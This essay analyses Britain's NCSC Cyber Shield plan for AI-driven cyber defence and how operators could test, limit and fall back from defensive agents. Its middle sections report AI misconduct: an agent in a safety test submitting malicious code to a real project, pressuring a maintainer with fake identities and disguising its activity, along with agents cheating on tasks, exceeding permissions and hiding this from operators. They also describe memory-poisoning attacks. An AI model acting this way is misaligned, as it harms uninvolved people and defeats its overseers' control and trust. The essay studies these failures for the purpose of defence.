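Britain wants to automate cyber defence on a much larger scale. The NCSC first mentioned its Cyber Shield in April 2026 and published a fuller plan on 7 July. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six functions the system needs. The consequences of a mistake would differ for each function.

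| Function | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI that can work in live systems | Make every other function unreliable |
| Agents that belong to separate organisations but can communicate securely | Let a compromised agent mislead the others |
| Automatic discovery and repair of software flaws | Stop the system that the repair was meant to protect |
| Sharing information between organisations to detect and contain intruders | Spread a false warning |
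| Scanning critical British internet addresses for weaknesses | Miss a weakness, or disturb a fragile old device |
| Rapid national action, such as blocking malicious domains | Cut off a legitimate service across the country |

The plan introduces these functions cautiously. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the AI will first find weaknesses and threats, then make repairs automatically, and later contain breaches and share information. The NCSC will start with government and critical infrastructure, then move to commercial products that more organisations can use. SecurityBrief UK reports that several parts of the plan need further research before anyone can deploy them.

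By November, the NCSC was describing Cyber Shield as a five-year programme in which it provides the central platform and data while companies build the defensive tools. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, was still asking how its members could take part. In September, the NCSC promised to publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and it has since added an AI chapter to its research problem book.

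If the five years began in 2026, the programme will finish in about 2031. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, so operators will need other protection before the programme finishes. Chismon says that organisations cannot rely on agents yet and should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

### Old equipment, cost and basic weaknesses

Security specialists have mostly welcomed Cyber Shield but doubt it can work as quickly as the NCSC hopes. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of Illumio argues that old infrastructure and slow patching will prevent many essential organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. He also doubts that public bodies and infrastructure operators can afford AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the weaknesses the agents find,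 or whether the findings will "disappear into the abyss".

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argues that most breaches come from weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these failures. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thinks the biggest challenge will be getting government and industry to share intelligence they can trust. Rik Ferguson of Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or industrial plant can be as disruptive as an attack.

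All five critics work for companies that sell security products or services. Illumio sells software that divides networks into separate parts, Immersive sells training, CybaVerse tests networks for weaknesses, AttackIQ sells software for testing defences, and Forescout sells tools for monitoring devices. The critics have a commercial interest in keeping attention on the problems their companies solve and in staying on good terms with a government that may soon buy from them. They may still be right, but independent evidence deserves more weight.

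The point about old equipment has the best independent support. According to a government plan cited by techUK, old systems make up about 28% of the government's technology. ITPro reports that the NCSC found many systems in the energy sector that were not designed to be connected to the internet. An agent can find flaws in such a system within minutes, but it cannot install a patch if the maker never wrote one. It might be able to restrict access to the system instead, but this is safe only if somebody knows what else depends on that access.

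Cost is harder to assess without a published budget for each operator. A water company would have to pay for the tools, connect them to old equipment and employ staff to check what the agents do. If the NCSC supplies the platform free but each company has to pay for the rest, the organisations with the weakest security may join last. The government could avoid this by paying for the smallest operators first.

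Jepson's argument about basic weaknesses is only partly right. Autonomous attack tools already look for default passwords and badly configured systems, so a red agent could find the same problems for the defender. Fixing them is riskier, because an agent that changes a default password on an old controller may lock out the engineers or break another program that uses the same password. Cyber Shield could therefore make basic weaknesses much easier to find but leave the organisation to do most of the work of removing them.

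### Low-risk tasks and national-scale defence

The Five Eyes guidance, which the NCSC helped to write, tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Two months later, the NCSC published a plan for Cyber Shield, whose agents would make significant changes to live systems in critical infrastructure. Taken literally, the guidance rules out much of what Cyber Shield is meant to do.

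Part of the conflict disappears because the first tasks, scanning for weaknesses and advising people, fit the guidance. For example, in a British government trial described in *When AI leaves the lab*, one team had six AI agents examine published government code in turn, each challenging the one before. A member of staff checked every line of the results before passing anything on.

The same conflict arises when agents repair systems and contain intruders. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use. Waiting for a complete solution is also dangerous, because attackers will not wait. In December, Peter Haigh, who set out the July plan, wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Donald McFarlane of the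 security company Xcape is more optimistic than Chismon and wants agents to gain autonomy step by step wherever people can limit and reverse their actions.

The main obstacle to doing this nationally is that an action can be low-risk in one organisation but high-risk across 5,000. Suppose a system blocks 1,000 new domains a day, and one of them is legitimate. In a single company, the mistake might lead to a few calls to the help desk. If 5,000 organisations use the same blocklist and the domain belongs to a payment service, they all lose the service at once.

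A national system could apply each block to 50 organisations first and wait an hour for complaints before extending it to the rest. A mistake that shows up within the hour would then reach only 1% of the organisations, but the other 4,950 would stay exposed to malicious domains for an hour longer. That delay may be acceptable for an ordinary fraud site but not for malware that spreads in minutes, so the NCSC would have to decide beforehand which threats justify skipping the wait and who has the legal authority to order this.

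Local control offers further protection. The July plan puts agents under the authority of the organisations that own the systems. The national platform could therefore recommend a block, and a hospital's own agent could check it against a list of services that patients depend on. The decision would then draw on local knowledge, but someone has to maintain the list. Small organisations, which most need others to defend them, are the least able to do that.

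The NCSC could reconcile its advice with its plan by authorising each type of action separately, according to where it happens and how many organisations it affects. Agents might be allowed to block known malicious domains automatically across the country within a year or two, but isolating a control server in a power station might always need an engineer's approval. An agent's good record of blocking domains would not justify letting it isolate control servers without approval.

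## Testing the system before relying on it

A hospital needs evidence of how an agent behaves on the hospital's own network before it lets the agent isolate even an office laptop without approval. A supplier's demonstration is weak evidence because the supplier chose the cases and ran them on a different network.

Thapa and colleagues call an AI system operationally trustworthy if it stays within bounds and staff can observe it, audit it and recover from its mistakes. It has to do this in realistic conditions, including missing information, deliberate manipulation and the time pressure of an emergency. The hospital could test its agent on four points:

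- Accuracy on its own data. An agent that has mostly seen office networks may mistake a scanner's nightly transfer of thousands of images for theft.
- Behaviour under attack and with missing data. Testers can hide instructions in an email, or cut off one building's logs for an hour. The agent should report the gap and not treat silence as a sign that all is well.
- Respect for limits. Testers can give the agent a good reason to isolate a server it has no permission to touch. They should count attempts as well as successes, because a blocked attempt means that only the permissions prevented a mistake.
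- Performance with its users. Analysts working with the agent should do better than analysts working without it on the same cases.

### From old logs to live work

It makes sense to start with the tests that can do least harm, because they will eliminate some agents before the risky tests begin.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Replays last year's logs and compares the agent's decisions with what investigators later established | What would have happened if the agent had acted |
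| Simulation | Lets the agent act on a copy of the network while testers attack it | Problems with anything missing from the copy, such as a forgotten old device |
| Silent running | Gives the agent live data and records what it would do, but gives it no power to act | The effects of its actions |
| Limited live trial | Lets it isolate up to 20 office laptops for 15 minutes each while analysts are on duty | How it handles rare events and more important machines |
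| Retesting | Repeats the earlier stages after each model update | Weaknesses that the same tests missed the first time |

Suppose last year's logs contain 40 confirmed intrusions and the agent catches 38, or 95%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. The agent should have no internet access during this stage. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved a few security exercises by finding the answers online. An agent could similarly look up any intrusion the hospital has described in public.

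If the hospital has 40 intrusions a year, a month of silent running would include only three or four. Testers would learn a lot about false alarms in that month but very little about detection, so they should also stage some attacks. Analysts should not see the agent's output at first, so that their decisions remain an independent comparison. When they and the agent disagree, somebody has to find out which was right, because otherwise the hospital learns only how often the agent agrees with its staff.

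Managers should decide before the live trial which failures would end it, such as one attempt to isolate a machine that is not on the list, because failures are easier to excuse after they have happened.

Thapa and colleagues point out that power stations and water plants run continuously, often on old equipment, and have only short periods to try anything new. Their operators therefore have to rely more on simulation and silent running, and a live trial on a controller may have to wait for the annual shutdown.

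### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the agent makes 300 decisions in the live trial without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the hospital can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate just below it. If the agent later makes 10,000 decisions a day, it could still fail up to 100 times a day.

A quick way to work out this limit is to divide three by the number of trials.

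| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the agent's future work. Thirty thousand trials on ordinary weekday logins provide little evidence of how the agent would handle ransomware on a public holiday.

Even a fair sample understates the danger from an attacker. Suppose the agent wrongly trusts one unusual kind of login, which makes up one event in 10,000. Three hundred random trials have only a 3% chance of including it, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use that kind of login every time, and the agent will fail every time. Random trials are useful for estimating how often the agent will fail by accident, but to test it against attacks, the hospital needs skilled testers who look for a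 failing case and change their methods as they learn. The hospital should record how long they take to find one.

### The test that reached a real software project

Tests can be dangerous too. In July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models search them for a protected piece of data over 122 runs. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

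In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the incident three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour.

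Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had all the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

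AISI (2026) then investigated why the model had behaved this way by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the summary stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, yet it still attacked when allowed to continue. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake.

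In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay started partway through the run that had led to the attack, so the 83% is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The company said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and that the safeguards on its general-release models had been off. It also accepted that the underlying failures might not be specific to cyber tests. In a separate analysis of similar incidents, Anthropic had already identified two recurring problems: a tendency to dismiss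 evidence that the surroundings were real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

A hospital would not normally run an agent under AISI's conditions, and a defensive agent is used for a different task. However, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 mainly to selected cyber security partners, so defenders have more reason than most to take the incident seriously. The replays suggest that telling an agent the truth about its surroundings may not restrain it, and that asking whether an action is harmful is a poor substitute for blocking it.

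The hospital should also test what its agent does when it cannot complete a task within the rules. Testers could ask the agent to stop an infection spreading from a server it is not allowed to isolate. The agent should respond by calling an analyst. If it looks for a way round its permissions, it should fail the test, even if it stops the infection.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. A hospital's simulation needs the same protections, because if the copy of the network is still connected to the real one, the test is a live trial with no limits on what the AI system can do.

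### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing broader evidence in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a file that another team was using and did not report doing so.

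The last column below shows what each rate would mean for an agent that handles 500 tasks a day, if it cheated as often at work as in the test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Tasks a day out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | About 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | About 255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 314 |

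A cyber-defence agent told to reduce the number of open alerts could cheat by closing them without investigating, or by turning off the sensor that raises them. Either would look like success on a manager's screen. Even four such cases a day could hide an intruder. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a concern that a model that takes shortcuts on minor tasks may cause more serious trouble where more is at stake.

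The rates are more useful for ruling models out than for predicting how often a model will cheat in a particular hospital. With the margin of error, the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Rates also vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the same model cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the model with the next lowest rate cheated 39% of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's own cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of the same number.

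Test results also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A defensive agent faces its hardest tasks during a serious attack, so its record in quiet months may be misleading. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. The hospital may therefore gain as much from removing shortcuts, for instance by denying the agent control over the sensors, as from choosing a better model.

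How well a model resists manipulation may not indicate how often it cheats. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best in Gray Swan's tests, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Anthropic's models did well on both tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so buyers have reason to want a second source.

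Agents also take unwanted shortcuts outside tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action.

An operator also cannot rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. This is another reason to keep the logs where the agent cannot edit them.

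### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common, which makes testing before release less reliable. Clues that reveal a test can be hard to remove. When AISI put an agent in a closed test environment in April 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified a person running the test and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research, despite efforts to hide such information.

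Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would help, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure whether models can distinguish a test from real use.

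In a hospital, mistaking a real emergency for a drill may be more dangerous than the reverse, because a defensive agent might then disconnect equipment it would otherwise leave alone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

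Silent running gives an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a simulation does, because the data is real, but the agent may still notice that its actions have no effect. The best check is to keep counting its attempts to exceed its permissions after the tests end. If a hospital's agent made no such attempts in 3,000 simulated tasks but made six in its first 3,000 live ones, the simulation was missing something important, and the hospital should withdraw the agent's authority to act alone.

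### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply only to the version the hospital tested, and a newer version is not always safer. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results. Because the tests were different, the second result does not show that OpenAI fixed the first problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's view that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

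Repeating every stage after every update may be impossible. If the full sequence takes three months and the supplier updates the model monthly, the hospital will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It could run only the recorded cases and the tests of limits on each update, which might take a day. It would then repeat the full sequence only for a new generation of model or a change in the agent's tools or permissions. The hospital should keep using the old version until the new one passes.

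Small declines in performance are hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. In 300 recorded cases, the old version would make about three mistakes and the new one about six, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff can learn more by running both versions on the same cases and examining each case where the two versions' decisions differ.

Operators often cannot look inside a model to find out what changed. A hospital that uses an open-weight model can examine it and keep the same version, but the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's results cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

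Outside evaluators can see more than most customers, but only on terms that the developer accepts. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's initial agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, though Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as the evaluators needed. Evaluators may also test a version with its safeguards off, as AISI did. This helps them judge the worst case, but it is not the version that a hospital buys.

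A government buyer should not treat an evaluator's report as approval of its own system. The buyer can ask which version the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the developer could remove anything from the published findings. It can also use the contract to require access for testing, advance notice of updates, time to test them, and permission to share the results with other public bodies.

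A health ministry buying for 200 hospitals is much more likely to get these terms than one hospital is. It could also pay a single team to test each update before any hospital installs it. The hospitals would still need to do their own silent running, because the central team's copy of a network will not include equipment found at only one hospital, such as an old scanner.

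## Preparing to work without the AI

An agent that passed every test can still fail, so the hospital needs a way to work without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's NCSC wants response plans to cover an agent's failure, its misuse and loss of control over it. The hospital's plan should also cover losing access to a working agent because a cable breaks or a government orders its removal, as happened with Claude at the Pentagon.

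### When to switch and who decides

| What has happened | Typical sign | First step | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | It misses too many test cases | Remove its power to act and go back to an older version | Days |
| An intruder controls it | It opens a file or uses a login that no task requires | Cancel its logins and keep a copy for investigators | Days or weeks |
| Something has cut it off | It stops replying, or its data stops arriving | Start the fallback before the service's time limit runs out | Hours or days |
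| The supplier or government withdraws it | A letter or an order | Move the work to staff or a replacement | Months, or for good |

The limit on wrong answers that Shelby recommends can trigger the fallback, but a limit strict enough to catch a decline quickly will also cause some needless switches. Suppose the hospital tests its agent every day on a fresh sample of 50 known attacks, and the agent normally misses 2% of them. If four misses in one day's test trigger the fallback, a healthy agent will cause a needless switch about once every eight weeks. If the agent's true miss rate rises to 10%, the test has a 75% chance of triggering the fallback on the first day. Raising the limit to six misses would nearly eliminate needless switches but cut that chance to 38%.

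ASD's ACSC warns that a compromised agent can disable defences while appearing to work normally. Defenders therefore need a way to detect intruders that does not rely on the agent, such as network records it cannot edit or a tripwire like a decoy file.

The shift leader should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, because managers may be asleep. Restarting it should require a more senior person and evidence that it is safe. But an attacker who knows the warning signs could fake them to make the hospital switch off its own defence. One answer is to reduce the agent's powers in steps. After an ambiguous sign, the shift leader could let it advise but not act, and cancel its logins only if the evidence gets stronger.

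Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in critical infrastructure should have more autonomy only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. Taking control in time depends on staff as well as software. If a stop button halts the AI in a second but the two analysts taking over need 40 minutes to log in and understand the situation, the network is undefended for that time.

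### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Suppose the hospital's agent is changing the password that the pharmacy program uses to reach its database, and has updated the database but not yet the program. Stopping the agent at that moment cuts the program off from the database, although finishing or reversing the change first would have been harmless. The hospital should list tasks that are unsafe to interrupt beforehand. An agent that is working properly can finish or reverse them before it stops, but if an intruder may control the agent, an engineer has to do this by hand.

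*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six ways to interrupt an agent, including pausing it, passing the decision to a person and rolling back. Rolling back returns the agent to an earlier saved point and then carries out "compensation actions" to reverse what it has already done elsewhere. Rolling back is the most demanding of the six because every tool the agent uses needs a way to undo its effects.

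As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, deleting the last part of the agent's conversation does not undo its file changes or recall the messages it sent. Saved copies of the whole system can restore the files but cannot recall a message. Holding outgoing actions in a queue until a separate program has checked them is safer, although the delay may be too long when an attack is spreading.

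Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect. If the agent asked a supplier for 200 new login cards and the connection then failed, repeating the request could produce 400. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking with the outside service before trying again. It also cites research on five agent frameworks in which faulty rollbacks led to a double payment and let malware past a check.

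### Restoring a version that staff can trust

An agent keeps notes from earlier tasks and consults them later, so a false note planted by an intruder can still influence it after the model is reinstalled. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested attempts to plant malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent, memory software and model, and about half of the attempts led to the intended harmful action. The main difficulty in repairing the agents was removing the bad memories while keeping the good ones.

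*memorywire* (2026) scores a clean-up with a formula:

Recovery = 2EU / (E + U) × R

E is the share of bad entries removed, U is the share of useful content kept, and R measures how well the clean-up stops the bad entries from coming back. A hospital that removes 90% of the bad entries, keeps 60% of the useful content and has no bad entries come back scores 0.72. A hospital that does nothing or wipes the whole memory scores zero.

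Software that scanned the entries for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible falsehood does not look suspicious. Combining records of where each entry came from with the ability to restore an earlier copy worked much better. But every automatic method short of wiping failed when an entry mixed something true with something harmful, so a person has to separate the two in an entry such as "Radiology's night number is 4417, and its computers need no security checks".

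A hospital could restore its agent in this order:

1. Cancel every login and key the agent held, and save a copy of its memory for investigators.
2. Reinstall the model, its instructions and its tools from copies that predate the intrusion, and check the model's hash.
3. Restore the memory from before the intrusion, and add later entries only after someone has checked them.
4. Repeat the recorded tests and the silent running.
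5. Return its permissions one at a time, with the least dangerous first.

The hospital needs to know when the intrusion began because only copies of the AI's memory made before then are sure to be clean. If the intrusion began three weeks ago and the oldest copy is a week old, the hospital has no clean copy and has to start with an empty memory.

Many safeguards for agents, including those for repair and recovery, still lack good evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source linked one of them to a particular attack. The safeguard had been tested against that attack in only 278 of those cases.

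### A security centre's first day without its agent

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that two-thirds of security teams cannot keep up. Suppose a hospital group's security centre receives 3,000 alerts a day. Its AI agent normally closes 2,700 and passes the other 300 to six analysts, who each work eight hours and need about five minutes per alert.

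At 7.40 one morning, the agent's login opens a decoy file of passwords. The shift leader cancels the agent's logins and then telephones the managers. By 8.30 an engineer has used the network records to list what the agent left unfinished, including nine isolated laptops and the half-changed pharmacy password, which the engineer fixes first.

The analysts now face all 3,000 alerts, which would take 250 hours to examine, and they have 48. Under the plan, they turn the old fixed rules back on to discard duplicates, then examine only the 450 alerts from systems that patients depend on. That should take about 38 hours and leave ten hours to investigate the agent.

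At eleven, the engineer finds that unusual activity on the agent's login began five days earlier. The agent has closed about 13,500 alerts since then, and checking them all would take more than 1,100 hours. The team picks out 120 that involve machines the agent had no reason to access. The team can do this only because the centre keeps its own record of every alert, as the university studied by Banstola and colleagues did in its ticketing system.

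In the afternoon the plan starts to fail. Two of the analysts joined after the agent arrived and have never searched raw logs by hand, so each alert takes them 12 minutes instead of 5. The team can now handle 464 alerts in the day, barely enough for the 450 urgent ones, and nobody has time for the 120. The shift leader borrows two analysts from a neighbouring hospital, which can spare them because it uses a different agent.

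At ten that night the agent is still off. The night shift receives a written list of the alerts nobody has examined, and the managers tell the wards that reconnecting a laptop will take longer than usual. The centre has monitored the essential systems throughout, but it does not know whether the intruder is still in one of the others.

### Whether skills fade

The two newer analysts had never learned to search logs by hand. Experienced staff may also lose a skill they no longer use, and the best-known evidence that AI can cause this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The study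 compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

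The study does not prove that AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have mattered. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, the average did drop from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm a fall of that size.

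A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
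| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| When researchers measured the later rate | While the doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people work without AI again. This is only partly reassuring for a security centre, because an attack takes the AI away from people who were using it the day before. Their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors, and the first few days may matter most.

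Experiments outside medicine also show worse performance after AI help. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026), AI improved results on tasks such as mathematics and reading, but afterwards people did worse without it and gave up more often. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people later solved logic puzzles alone less well than their results with AI suggested. Managers therefore have to test staff without the agent to know whether they could cope without it.

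No published study appears to have measured whether working with AI makes security analysts, control-room operators or military staff worse at working without it. In the closest study from cyber security, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people who started with a language model's help did better when they later worked on tasks alone, perhaps because they had learned from it. But the experiment was short, so it is weak evidence of what happens after two years of daily use.

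The worry in these fields therefore rests on argument. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that if AI does all the basic alert handling and log analysis, junior analysts will never get the practice they need to become experts. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* makes a similar case about soldiers who leave navigation and observation to machines. The argument about junior analysts is more convincing, because a centre can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it if the people who had it are replaced by people who never learned it.

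### Measuring lost service

The usual measure of an outage's damage is the area between normal and actual service over time:

Lost service = ∫ (normal service − actual service) dt

If an attack cuts a service to 40% of normal for ten hours, the loss is 0.6 × 10, or 6 service-hours, the same as a complete six-hour outage.

Suppose AI shortens this outage to two hours, which reduces the loss to 1.2 service-hours. But the staff get out of practice, so when the AI is unavailable the outage lasts 20 hours and the loss is 12 service-hours. If p is the share of incidents in which the AI is unavailable, the average loss is 12p + 1.2(1 − p). This exceeds the original loss of 6 service-hours only when p is above 4.8/10.8, or about 44%. Few operators would expect to lose their AI that often, so on this calculation they should install it.

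Practice raises the threshold.

| Outage when the AI is missing | Service-hours lost | AI does harm on average if missing in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 12 | 44% of incidents |
| 15 hours | 9 | 62% |
| 12 hours | 7.2 | 80% |
| 10 hours, as before the AI | 6 | Never |

The 44% is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the AI is equally likely to be unavailable in every incident. An attacker who knows that staff depend on the AI will try to disable it first. In a carefully planned attack, the chance that the AI is unavailable could therefore be close to 100%, even if it has worked in every minor incident for years. The AI could also fail without an attack. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI struggles most in crises unlike those in its training data, which are also the crises that cause the most damage.

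Suppose an operator has 20 incidents a year and the AI is unavailable in two. If all 20 are alike, the AI cuts the yearly loss from 120 service-hours to about 46. Now suppose those two are serious attacks in which the attacker disables the AI and stops the service completely. The operator loses 10 service-hours in each with practised staff and 20 with unpractised staff. The AI still reduces the yearly total, from 128 to about 62, but it doubles the loss from each serious attack if relying on it has left staff unpractised.

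The AI saves 86 service-hours in the 18 ordinary incidents but adds 20 lost hours in the two serious ones, so it does more harm than good if an hour lost in a serious attack matters more than about 4.3 times as much as an hour lost in an ordinary incident. That probably isn't the case for a tax office, but it could easily be for a hospital whose backup fuel runs out after 12 hours.

### Rehearsing, and what it costs

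Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope". They want the state to rehearse a fallback for every function it cannot lose, on a public schedule, and to send the results to the regulator. Kunertova likewise wants NATO to maintain secondary systems and rehearse using them. The regulator could also order an unsafe service to switch to its fallback for a limited time, subject to court review, much as an aviation authority can ground a fleet.

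The Estonian group concludes from the 2017 identity-card failure that alternatives should carry real traffic in normal times, so that nobody has to start one for the first time in an emergency. But the alternative in that case was another digital system, so the case does not show that people could take over from an AI. That is harder because people need practice as well as equipment.

NATO's cyber defence centre runs a large annual exercise, Locked Shields, in which allies practise defending networks. To test a country's fallbacks, the organisers of an exercise have to take the AI away, preferably without warning and in the middle of a simulated attack. They could then measure how long staff took to notice, how long they took to switch, and how many hours of service they lost compared with a team that kept its AI. They should also include suppliers, because the staff who know the old system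 may work for one of them.

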